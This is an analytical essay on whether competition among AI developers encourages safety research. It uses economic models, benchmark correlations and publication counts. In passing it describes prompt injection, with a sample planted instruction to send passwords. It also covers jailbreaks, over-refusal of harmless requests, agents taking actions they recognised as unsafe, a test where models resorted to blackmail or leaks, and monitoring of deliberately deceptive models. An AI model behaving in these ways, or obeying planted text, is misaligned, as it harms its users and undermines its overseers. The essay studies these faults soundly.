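The model's result depends on how buyers compare the products, and users seem to notice even less difference between them than tests show. Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in mid-November 2026 with 1526 points, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The tenth model, from Meta, had 1497. On Arena's rating scale, a gap that size means people would prefer the first model to the tenth about 54% of the time. Google, Meta and Anthropic took all ten places, leaving none for OpenAI, which had shared the top of Epoch's index three weeks earlier. These voters are judging short answers and aren't paying for them, so their preferences are only a rough guide to what a business would buy.

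Δ measures how fiercely developers compete on price, which can't be inferred from how close their models are in quality. Some recent prices suggest fierce competition. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. On 17 November OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists, also down from $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. The matching cuts look like rivalry, but firms that follow each other's price lists to avoid a price war can also end up with identical prices. Outsiders can't quantify Δ because they don't know what the models cost to run.

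OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are usually close enough to neck and neck for the escape-competition effect to apply to safety features their customers want. Other developers are more like laggards. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Fiercer competition may reduce these developers' reward for matching a safety feature that the leaders already offer. A leading developer can end up in the same position on a single feature. If a rival adds a protection that buyers want, the developer has to match it to win those buyers back, and in a price war it earns little for doing so.

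## Sorting safety work by who gains from it

In the car model, rivalry encourages research only on features that buyers will pay for. To predict how rivalry affects a piece of AI safety work, then, it helps to know who gains from it. Three questions sort most projects:

1. Who suffers if the fault occurs, the buyer or outsiders?
2. Does the fix make the product better, worse or no different for the buyer?
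3. Would the developer do the same work as capability research?

### What the answers mean

The effect on the buyer matters most, because it determines whether the developer can earn anything from the fix. A fix that makes the product better for buyers is customer-valued safety work, and competition between closely matched developers should increase it. If buyers notice no difference and only outsiders gain, the fix is external-harm safety work, like the chimney filter. A fix that protects outsiders but makes the product slower, more expensive or less helpful is a costly safeguard, and the developer risks losing customers by adding it.

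Buyers usually care more about preventing failures that harm them than failures that harm others, but there are exceptions in both directions. Suppose a law firm's AI agent emails a client's contract to a stranger. The client is an outsider, but she may sue or take her business elsewhere, so the firm will pay for an agent that doesn't do this. Conversely, a chatbot that flatters people, or that lonely people can't put down, harms the person paying for it, yet she may prefer it to a blunter rival. If customers dislike a fix, competition won't reward it, even if it protects them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and are allegedly addictive by design.

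The capability question is whether a developer would do the safety work anyway to make its model more capable. Suppose a baker buys a new oven because it bakes better bread, and the oven also burns fuel more cleanly, so the flats get less smoke. The residents benefit, but only as long as cleaner burning also improves the bread. Likewise, safety work that a developer would do just to improve capabilities is weak evidence about whether competition leads developers to do safety research that capability teams would skip.

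### Six kinds of safety work

The table applies the questions to six kinds of work. The answers are judgements, and some are uncertain.

| Work | Who suffers from the fault | Effect of the fix on the buyer | Would capability teams do it? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing false statements | Mostly the buyer | Better | Largely | Customer-valued |
| Resisting instructions hidden in documents and web pages | The buyer, and people whose data the buyer holds | Better | Partly | Customer-valued |
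| Refusing fewer harmless requests | The buyer | Better | Largely | Customer-valued |
| Blocking help with biological or cyber attacks | Outsiders | No different, or worse | No | External-harm or costly safeguard |
| Keeping agents within what they were authorised to do | The buyer today, everyone if the system is far stronger | Better, unless it slows the agent down | Partly | Both customer-valued and external-harm |
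| Research on misaligned goals in future systems | Everyone | No different for now | Mostly not | Mostly external-harm |

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, so it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Developers reduce false statements by training models on questions with checkable answers, rewarding them for admitting uncertainty, and letting them look things up. Buyers benefit directly from this work. Strauss and colleagues note that invented material in legal documents has already created liability risks, which gives lawyers a reason to want more accurate models. Outsiders gain less, because an accurate model can still write convincing propaganda for a customer who asks for it.

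An AI agent reads emails, documents and web pages while it works, and the underlying model receives that text in the same stream as its user's instructions. An attacker can plant an instruction in a web page, such as "send the user's passwords to this address", and the agent may obey. Developers train models to treat such text as information rather than instructions, and they limit what an agent can do after reading something untrusted. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used a test called InjecAgent to measure how well models released in 2024 and 2025 resist these attacks. Among 18 models that also completed two other safety tests, the share of attacks resisted ranged from 31% to 94%, counting only valid responses. A business choosing an agent to handle its email would pay more for one that resists more attacks.

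Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also teach it to refuse innocent ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Developers collect examples like this and train the model to answer them. Wang and colleagues measured a related fault by asking models to judge records of what agents had done. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, while OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97%. The test's usual headline score hides this fault, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models. Reducing false alarms improves the product, and it counts as safety research mainly because safety training caused the problem. This work could put outsiders at risk if it also let dangerous requests through. Across 18 models, though, Wang and colleagues found almost no relation between recognising harmless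 records and avoiding harmful tasks, but that result changed considerably when they left out one company's models.

Developers try to block help with biological or cyber attacks by training models to refuse, running separate programs that scan requests and answers, or altering a model so that it loses dangerous knowledge (called "unlearning"). Most buyers never ask for such help, so they notice these safeguards only if scanning adds cost or delay. But the safeguards may block legitimate work by vaccine researchers and security testers, and attackers are customers who would pay for the blocked help. Wang and colleagues gave models the 44 harmful multi-step tasks in the public part of the AgentHarm test. On a scale where 1 means no progress on the tasks, two models from the French company Mistral scored 0.24. Llama-3.1-8B scored best, at 0.89, but the test counts a failed attempt as safe, so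 a model can score well because it is unable to do the tasks.

An AI agent can exceed its authority even when no one is attacking it. Asked to free up disk space, it might delete a folder it should have left alone or use a password it happens to find. Developers restrict the agent's permissions, make it ask before irreversible steps, or have a second model watch it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 tests and found several in which agents recognised an action as unsafe and did it anyway. Safety instructions in the prompt cut unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers over long tasks, found open-weight models relying on assumptions they hadn't checked.

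Researchers who study misaligned goals want to know whether a future system could pursue aims that its developer didn't intend, and how anyone would find out. Some deliberately train a small model to be deceptive and check whether standard safety training removes the deception. Others put models in invented situations, as in a 2025 test by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which an agent can resort to blackmail or leak secrets. When Wang and colleagues ran it, Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85% of decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Interpretability researchers look inside a model for patterns that correspond to concepts such as deception. Customers get little from any of this today, though a developer that understands its models better may also find ways to make them more useful.

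### One project on both sides

Research on keeping agents within their authority could both protect a customer's files today and later help prevent people from losing control of a far stronger system, which would harm everyone. Giving the whole project one label hides this, so it works better to ask who gains from each extra piece of spending.

Suppose a developer is level with its rival and can build one of two versions of a safeguard (all figures are illustrative). The basic version stops careless mistakes and costs £4 million. Being the only seller to offer it would bring in £6 million, because customers want to avoid losing their files. The stronger version also catches an agent that is trying to hide what it does. It costs £9 million and would bring in £6.5 million, since few customers have encountered such an agent. It would also prevent an expected £60 million of harm to outsiders.

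As with the cleaner car, the developer gains Δ times the leader's profit. Under full collusion, the basic version is worth £3 million, so it doesn't pay. In a price war it's worth £6 million, so the developer builds it. Rivalry never makes the stronger version pay, because that version is worth at most £6.5 million to the developer. It costs £5 million more than the basic version, and the extra spending would earn £0.5 million from customers and do £60 million of good for everybody else.

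It is unclear how much the basic version would help with a far stronger system. The techniques overlap. For example, one proposal for handling an untrusted model is to have a weaker, trusted model check its code for deliberate sabotage, and a similar check could catch ordinary bugs for customers. But a limit that stops a careless agent may not stop one that is looking for a way around it.

A safeguard that blocks cyber attacks can also protect the developer's customers, since a bank that buys an AI model could be the target of an attack planned with the same model. The bank still has little reason to pay extra for the safeguard, because an attacker can use the model whether or not the bank subscribes.

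### What capability research does anyway

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety scores follow general capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using the single dimension along which the models differed most, which captured 71% of the variation. Then they calculated a rank correlation between the capability score and each safety test. A value of 1 means the safety test ranks the models in the same order as capability does, 0 means there is no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed.

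| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Expressing the right amount of confidence | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals ("jailbreaks") | Three attack methods | −0.28 to −0.43 |
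| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. About half of the safety tests largely tracked capability, so a developer could raise those scores just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". In their figures, more capable models tend to make false statements less often but have more dangerous knowledge, which supports the table's answers on both. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, an early model that couldn't have helped anyone design a weapon.

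However, the correlations don't show which fixes buyers want. A doctor would value a model whose confidence matches its accuracy, yet calibration correlates only weakly with capability. The correlation also depends on the test. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the correlation was 0.95 instead of 0.20, because the Brier score also rewards correct answers.

The evidence from newer models is less clear. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge exams. Models that scored higher completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60 across 20 models) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (−0.44 across 21). When the researchers added newer models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16 and became too uncertain to interpret. Resistance to jailbreaks was almost unrelated to capability in the original group (0.08) and had a modest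 positive correlation with it in the larger group (0.34), whereas the 2024 study found negative correlations.

Tests of agents also give mixed results. *LPS-Bench* found that agents built on more capable models were generally safer, but Li and colleagues list several tests with early signs that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. These tests measure different faults, so both findings could be right.

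Deliberate safety work seems to matter. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety-specific training reduced vulnerability much more than growing capability would predict. Wang and colleagues also found that models from different companies often had similar exam scores but different safety scores. They don't claim to know the cause, but one plausible reason is that some companies put more work into safety and that capability research alone wouldn't have produced the same result.

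### What companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They sorted the papers into nine approaches and asked how each might help the companies through reputation, regulation or more useful products. The table summarizes their assessment.

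| Approach | Papers | Effect on usefulness | Reputation and regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 31 | Models follow requests much better | Fewer offensive or unlawful answers |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect but possibly large | Attracts technical staff; may help meet rules, or hasten them |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Opens up higher-stakes uses | Avoids embarrassing failures |
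| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some lessons for improving models | Supports safety claims; governments increasingly require them |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Could limit what systems can do | Weak while the danger seems distant |
| Honesty | 3 | More dependable answers | Builds trust in medicine and finance |
| New, safer kinds of AI system | 2 | Unlikely soon | Weak |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little | Helps with privacy law |
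| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Little | Could alarm the public and increase liability |

Human feedback, robustness and honesty improve products most directly, and together they account for 44 of the 80 papers. The four approaches that do little to make products more useful, or might make them less useful, account for eight. This is roughly what one would expect if companies mostly research what their customers will pay for. Interpretability fits this pattern less well, because it accounts for 19 papers but benefits products only indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may be the reason.

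The counts probably understate research that customers value, because they cover only published papers and companies may keep quiet about work that would help a competitor. They also group work by method rather than by who gains from it. Human feedback includes both the training that makes today's chatbots helpful and speculative schemes for supervising systems smarter than people. Robustness covers driverless cars that misread odd stop signs as well as chatbots that people trick into discussing bioweapons.

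Strauss and colleagues looked at a much larger set of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. Company research concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

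Figures from Strauss and colleagues allow a rough check on the sorting. False answers mostly hurt customers, while misinformation mostly hurts other people. About 1.6% of the companies' papers are on accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors, which is twice the universities' 0.8%. About 0.5% are on misinformation, a third of the universities' 1.5%. The numbers are small (24 company papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation, after adjusting for shared authorship), and they come from searching titles and abstracts for keywords. Besides commercial incentives, Strauss and colleagues blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think has drawn companies away from harms that are already happening. A peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), covers the same set of papers.

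Later counts of the whole field show it growing and changing. *Brainrot* (2026) found over 2,000 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, about 12% of the total, compared with about 600, or 9%, in 2022. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacks, defences and limiting dangerous capabilities rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 shares appear to be based on only a few dozen papers. The shift doesn't show whether outsiders gain more than customers, because defences against attack include both protecting a customer's inbox and stopping a would-be poisoner.

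Companies' share of this research depends on how one counts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined about 2,300 safety papers. Google DeepMind's researchers co-wrote 107 of them but led only 42.

### Is sorting by motive reliable?

One objection to sorting safety work this way is that it requires guessing at motives, which are often mixed and which companies have reason to misdescribe. Ren and colleagues note that people may mistake a paper for safety research because a safety team wrote it, that a company under pressure may advertise safety scores that rise with capability anyway, and that researchers may describe ordinary work as safety to win a grant. Delaney and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research.

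Counting safety staff is difficult for the same reason. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate by the data firm Glass.ai that 373 of more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies work full time on safety. Anthropic replied that the figure for its staff, 119, was far too low because safety work is spread across its teams. Nobody can check either number without agreeing on which jobs count as safety work.

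The three questions avoid much of this because they concern effects. If an engineer stops an agent from deleting files, the customer gains just as much whether the engineer feared catastrophe or wanted a bonus. It is harder to tell whether capability researchers would have done the same work, but one sign would be whether the problem shrinks as models improve without targeted safety training.

People can also misjudge effects. Ren and colleagues gave plausible arguments for and against treating several areas as separate from capability research, and found that such arguments predicted the measurements poorly. Older tests that try to confuse a model with adversarial text had correlations with capability as high as 0.82, while jailbreak tests had negative ones, although the verbal arguments for both sound much the same. Where a measurement exists, it should count for more than the judgements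 in the table of six kinds.

Who gains from a piece of safety work can also change over time. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, and in 2017 there were no chatbot customers to pay for it. By 2022 it was making language models much better at following instructions, which gave companies a strong commercial reason to use it.

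## Whether the developer keeps the gain

Training on human feedback produced chatbots that people would pay for, but it gave no developer a lasting lead, because the method was public and rivals soon used it too. The escape-competition effect works only if buyers value a safety advance and the developer makes money from it. The developer may fail to make money because buyers can't see the improvement or because rivals copy it, and some of the gain may go to firms that build products on the model.

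### Safety that buyers can't see

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can ruin a market, using second-hand cars as his example. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, which makes the average car worse and lowers the price again. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI systems, whose users often can't check quality even after using them.

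The problem is worse because AI developers choose their products' quality. Suppose buyers would pay 25% more for a safer agent but can't distinguish it from one whose developer only claims it's safer. A developer then earns as much by making the claim without doing the research, so the research adds nothing to its profit. More competition doesn't change that. Buyers who know they can't tell the agents apart won't pay extra for either.

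Buyers can learn about common faults by using a product. A law firm soon notices if a chatbot invents court cases. Rare faults are much harder to detect. Suppose one agent destroys important data once in 100,000 tasks and a safer rival does so once in 200,000 (illustrative figures). A business that runs 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no such failure from the first agent and a 95% chance from the second, so it can learn almost nothing from its own record about which to buy. The same business can probably tell within a few days which agent writes better code. This difference favours capability research over research on rare failures, even if buyers care about both.

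In theory, developers could solve this by publishing test results. If outsiders can verify the results, the safest developer has a reason to publish, the next safest then publishes so that buyers don't assume it is less safe than it is, and so on down to the least safe. Economists call this unravelling. Erlei and colleagues point out that it often stops partway, because sellers publish flattering results and leave out the others or make them hard to find. They also note that model cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits, vary widely in how informative they are.

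Independent checks have helped in other markets. Hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and customers to choose cleaner restaurants. Public report cards in healthcare influenced patients' choices but also gave providers a reason to be selective about whom they treated.

Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose between AI systems of uncertain quality. Participants did three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality systems ("lemons"). Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw each system's accuracy score. A third group, in the market with the most lemons, also saw each system's data quality score.

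Without any information, people used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. The accuracy score alone helped people avoid lemons. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling of lemons, but it shrank when lemons dominated the market. People who saw both scores avoided the lemons but still delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They did about 20% worse than if they had delegated every decision.

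An incomplete label can therefore steer buyers towards better products, and a complete one doesn't guarantee that they will buy. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether labels would encourage research, because the pool of systems was fixed and no seller chose how much to invest. It also measured accuracy, which is easier to score than safety.

Outside testers can measure how often a model resists a known attack, and they can stop a developer from publishing only its best results. But they can't easily measure a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, or resistance to an attack that nobody has invented yet. Some tests, such as AgentHarm, also give incompetent models better safety scores. Testing helps a developer earn money from the safety properties that the tests cover, but it may pull research away from other safety properties.

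### What rivals can copy

Even if buyers can see that a model is safer, its developer can charge extra only until a rival matches it. Aghion, Howitt and Prantl (2015), in *Patent rights, product market reforms, and innovation*, study this with a version of the 2005 model. They treat the copying rate h as a measure of how weak patent protection is. A neck-and-neck firm's research effort is

z₀ = 2Δπ₁ / (ρ + h + √((ρ + h)² + 2Δπ₁))

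where ρ measures how much less firms value later profit than present profit. If ρ is zero, this is the same as the formula for n₀ in the 2005 model. A higher copying rate lowers the effort, and it also shrinks the amount by which rivalry raises the effort.

The table uses illustrative values, with π₁ = 0.25, ρ = 0 and time in years.

| Average time to copy a leader | Copying rate (h) | Effort under full collusion (Δ = 0.50) | Effort in a price war (Δ = 1.00) |
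|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Four years | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| One year | 1 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Three months | 4 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

If nobody can copy, a price war adds 0.21 to each firm's effort. If copying takes three months, a price war still doubles the effort but adds only 0.03. If safety features spread as quickly as general capability, the four-month lag of open-weight models would correspond to a copying rate of about three a year, but nobody has measured whether they spread that quickly.

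Some copying can help innovation overall. In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) modelled firms that can get several steps ahead of each other. They found that a little imitation almost always sped up growth, because it brought firms back level with each other, which is when they do the most research. The exceptions were markets where competition was already close to its maximum. A lot of imitation always slowed growth, which fell towards zero as copying became very easy.

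In the 2015 study, Aghion, Howitt and Prantl also examined how the European Union's 1992 single market programme, which increased competition, affected research spending in 13 manufacturing industries across 17 countries from 1987 to 2003. Spending rose in countries where patent rights had been strong since before the reform, but not in countries with weaker rights. The increase was larger in industries where inventors value patents more, except in electrical and optical equipment.

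Countries with strong patents differ from the others in many ways, so the comparison between industries within those countries is more convincing than the comparison between countries. The exception makes the result harder to apply to AI, because European statistics put computers in that category. Still, the pattern fits the theory that competition encourages research more when inventors can keep the gains from their inventions.

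Safety researchers often publish their methods instead of keeping them secret. Suppose three equally large developers could each prevent £20 million of harm a year with the same fix (illustrative figures). If the inventor keeps the fix secret, it prevents £20 million of harm a year. If it publishes the fix and the others adopt it, the total is £60 million. Society gains most from this wider adoption, but the inventor loses the extra profit it could earn while its rivals lacked the fix.

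This conflict is sharpest for safety work that customers value, because competition gives developers the most reason both to do that work and to keep it secret. A developer gives up little by publishing a fix that protects only outsiders, since no buyer was going to pay for it. A developer that already uses a costly safeguard would prefer its rivals to adopt it too, since they would then have the same disadvantage.

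A developer can also keep only part of its work secret, publishing an idea but withholding the training data and engineering details, which slows copying without preventing it. Publishing also has benefits, such as a better reputation and easier hiring of researchers. Even a developer that keeps everything secret may lose its lead when employees change jobs or when a rival trains a model on the answers of the developer's model.

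### Sharing the revenue with a specialist

Many people use AI models through products that other companies build on them, such as a travel agency's customer service chatbot. When a safer model makes such a product more valuable, the model's developer and the company that built the product have to divide the gain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this with one developer of a general-purpose model and one specialist that adapts it.

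In their simplest example, the developer first raises the model's safety from zero, at a cost equal to the square of the increase. The specialist then raises it further, at a cost equal to the square of its own increase. The finished product earns revenue equal to its final safety level, so customers pay for safety in this example.

The two companies would together earn the most if each added 0.5, for a final level of 1. But if they split the revenue equally, each receives only half of what its own safety work brings in, so each adds only 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. Each then earns 0.1875, although both would earn 0.25 if they could each commit to adding 0.5. They face no rival, so the shortfall comes entirely from sharing the revenue.

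A weak rule can make this worse. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.40, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then add no safety of its own, because the specialist must reach 0.40 alone to sell anything. The developer earns 0.20 instead of 0.1875, the specialist earns only 0.04, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever costs have this shape and the two companies share revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire.

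If the regulator instead requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1, both companies earn 0.25. Neither would have done this alone, because each would have been tempted to stop early and rely on the other's work. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

### Competing firms that share one model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a developer that sells access to one model to several competing firms. For example, if a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose business or pay a fine. Firms can reduce such accidents by training the model on more safety data.

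The provider first decides how much safety data to buy for the shared model. It then bargains with each firm separately over an access fee. Each firm can buy more data for its own version of the model, and finally the firms choose how much to sell. A firm's cost of serving one unit of demand, including accidents, is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is how much accidents add before any extra safety training. The firm buys k data points and the provider buys n (counted from 1, to allow for the model's initial safety). The exponent β measures how quickly data reduces accidents. The other exponent, ρ, is between 0 and 1 because the provider's data is less relevant to each firm's work than the firm's own. (It has nothing to do with the ρ in the copying formula.)

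Each firm buys data until another point would cost more than it saves. If a data point costs λ, the firm buys

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

So each firm has a target, k_m, and buys whatever the provider hasn't already supplied. The target depends on A, the sensitivity of the firm's profit to its costs:

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq* / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

q* = (1 − a − w) / (2 + γ(m − 1))

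m is the number of firms, M is the size of the market, w is the provider's cost of running the model for one unit, and q* is roughly how much each firm sells per customer. Rivalry, γ, measures how similar the firms' products are, from 0 (unrelated) towards 1 (identical).

The table gives A for two firms, using the illustrative values M = 1 and 1 − a − w = 1. The other columns show the sensitivity that would lead firms to invest the amount that maximises either the industry's total profit or that profit plus consumers' benefit from the products. Neither benchmark counts the harm that accidents do to consumers.

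| Similarity of products (γ) | Firms' own sensitivity (A) | Best for industry profit | Best for industry and consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

As products become more alike, two effects move A in opposite directions. A firm with lower costs takes more sales from its rival, which strengthens its reason to invest. But each firm also sells less, so it saves less from a lower cost per unit. The second effect is larger until γ reaches about 2/3, and after that the first is slightly larger. Sales fall partly because customers in the model value variety and buy less when two products duplicate each other, which isn't quite what people mean by fiercer competition.

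Tsoy concludes that competition generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profit. In the table, too, A is above that benchmark whenever the products overlap at all. Sales taken from a rival benefit the firm but not the industry, so the benchmark falls quickly as γ rises. But a firm at γ = 2/3 still invests less than a firm with no rival. If β = 1, its data target is about 8% lower. An escape-competition effect would mean that firms invest more as rivalry grows, not just that they invest more than the industry would choose.

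Adding competitors can make each firm invest much less, but still far more than would be best for the firms' joint profit. At γ = 2/3, moving from two firms to ten cuts A from 0.42 to 0.17 and the industry benchmark from 0.28 to 0.03.

### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider's safety data helps every firm that uses the model, so it is often cheaper for the provider to buy data once than for each firm to buy its own. But the provider pays for the data before it bargains over fees. By then it can't take the investment back, and each firm agrees to pay only part of what the safer model is worth to it. If the provider's bargaining power is φ = 0.5 and firms pay a fixed subscription, the provider collects half the gain. It collects less with fees per unit of use, because a higher price per use also reduces the firm's sales.

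Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten firms, φ and ρ are both 0.5, and data costs the provider a tenth of what it costs a firm. The provider would buy 625 data points, which are worth as much to each firm as 25 points of its own. The best number for the industry would be 2,500, worth 50 to each firm. If each firm's target is 60, it buys 35 points itself instead of the 10 it would need if the provider bought 2,500. The firms together would gain by paying the provider to buy more, but each negotiates alone.

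In this example, the provider's underinvestment doesn't change the final level of safety, because the firms buy the missing data themselves. It only wastes money, since they spend a third more on that data than the provider would have. Underinvestment can reduce safety when the firms buy no data of their own, which tends to happen when there are many of them. It could also matter for faults that a firm can't fix from outside, such as dangerous knowledge in the underlying model.

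The same gap-filling explains why a minimum standard doesn't backfire in Tsoy's model. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the specialist doesn't make up for a developer's low investment until a rule forces it to, so the rule gives the developer a new way to save money. Tsoy's firms already make up the difference, so a minimum standard for them never reduces the provider's investment. The models disagree because they make different assumptions about costs and competition, and there is no direct evidence on which assumptions are closer to the truth.

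Tsoy's model covers only a small part of the AI safety problem. It excludes catastrophic risks and deals with ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more data. It also assumes that the AI model and its accidents have small effects on firms' costs, so no firm can use the AI model to drive the others out of business. Harm to outsiders affects investment only if a firm ends up paying for it.

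The main model has only one AI developer, which is its most serious limit for studying competition between developers. Tsoy sketches an extension with several developers and argues that having several would lower their fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. But the sketch assumes that the companies buying AI models choose a developer before any developer invests, so no developer can win a customer by being safer. This assumption rules out the escape-competition effect among developers. Tsoy's results are therefore useful evidence about the companies that buy AI models, but provide little evidence about how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google respond to each other.

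### When safety lets a newcomer catch up

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models rivalry between developers, but it examines how easily a newcomer can enter the market. An established company risks its reputation if its model behaves badly, while a newcomer attracts less attention and can adopt a lower safety standard. Each company trains a simple statistical model on data that it labels partly with the most useful answers and partly with the safest ones. The two sets of answers conflict, so the company with the stricter standard gives up some performance.

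That sacrifice limits how far the established company can pull ahead. Even if it has unlimited data, a newcomer with a looser standard can match its performance with a finite amount. If the established company's data is limited, the newcomer needs a similar amount at first, but its requirement grows more slowly as the established company's data grows. With values that Jagadeesan and colleagues chose to resemble language models, a 16-fold increase in the established company's data raises the newcomer's requirement only 8-fold over a middle range. Beyond that range, further increases barely raise the amount the newcomer needs.

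For a developer that leads on capability, the stricter standard therefore earns no money and also shortens the lead it gained from capability research. The newcomer's advantage from its lower standard shrinks as the two standards get closer. But the result assumes that customers choose purely on performance and that safety always reduces performance. If customers could see which model was safer and cared about the difference, the newcomer would lose sales because of its lower standard.

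## How rivalry affects safety work that no customer pays for

If customers choose purely on performance, safety work brings in no extra revenue, and the car model's formula gives zero safety research at every level of rivalry. Developers still do some of this work, perhaps because they fear a catastrophe that would destroy their own business or because their leaders care enough about outsiders to give up profit. Rivalry affects both motives and the cost of the work.

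### Costly safeguards in a two-firm market

How much a costly safeguard hurts the developer that adopts it depends on how easily buyers can leave. Economists often study this with a model that goes back to Harold Hotelling in 1929. Buyers are spread evenly along a street of length 1, with a firm at each end, and each buys one unit from one of the two. Distance stands for taste, so a buyer near one end prefers that firm's style of product, and each unit of distance from a firm lowers the product's value to her by t. When t is low, buyers hardly care which firm they use, so a lower t means stronger rivalry.

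Let d be the value of the first firm's product to buyers minus the value of its rival's, and let p₁ and p₂ be the two prices, measured above the cost of serving a buyer. A buyer at distance x from the first firm is indifferent between the two when

d − p₁ − tx = −p₂ − t(1 − x)

Everyone closer than that buys from the first firm, so its market share is

x = 1/2 + (d − p₁ + p₂)/(2t)

Each firm chooses the price that maximises price times market share, given the other's price. For the first firm that is p₁ = (t + d + p₂)/2, and for its rival p₂ = (t − d + p₁)/2. Solving the two together gives the first firm a price of t + d/3 and a share of (t + d/3)/(2t). Its profit is therefore

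(t + d/3)²/(2t)

Two firms with equally good products earn t/2 each. If one adopts a safeguard that makes its product worth 0.6 less to every buyer, then d = −0.6 (all values are illustrative).

| t (lower means more rivalry) | Profit without the safeguard | Profit with it | Loss | Loss as a share of profit | Market share with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.18 | 36% | 40% |
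| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.16 | 64% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 96% | 10% |

In absolute terms, the safeguard costs the firm slightly less as rivalry grows, because the firm has less profit to lose. If the safeguard also saved the firm 0.17, perhaps by preventing a lawsuit, the firm would adopt it at t = 0.5, where rivalry is stronger, but not at t = 1.

But the firm also has to cover fixed costs, such as training the next model. Suppose these come to 0.05. With the safeguard, the firm keeps 0.27 after those costs at t = 1 and 0.04 at t = 0.5. At t = 0.25 it loses 0.045, so it has to drop the safeguard or close.

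Outsiders also get less protection as rivalry grows. At t = 0.25, nine in ten buyers use the rival's product, which has no safeguard. Those buyers probably include the people who want help that the safeguard blocks, since they have the strongest reason to switch.

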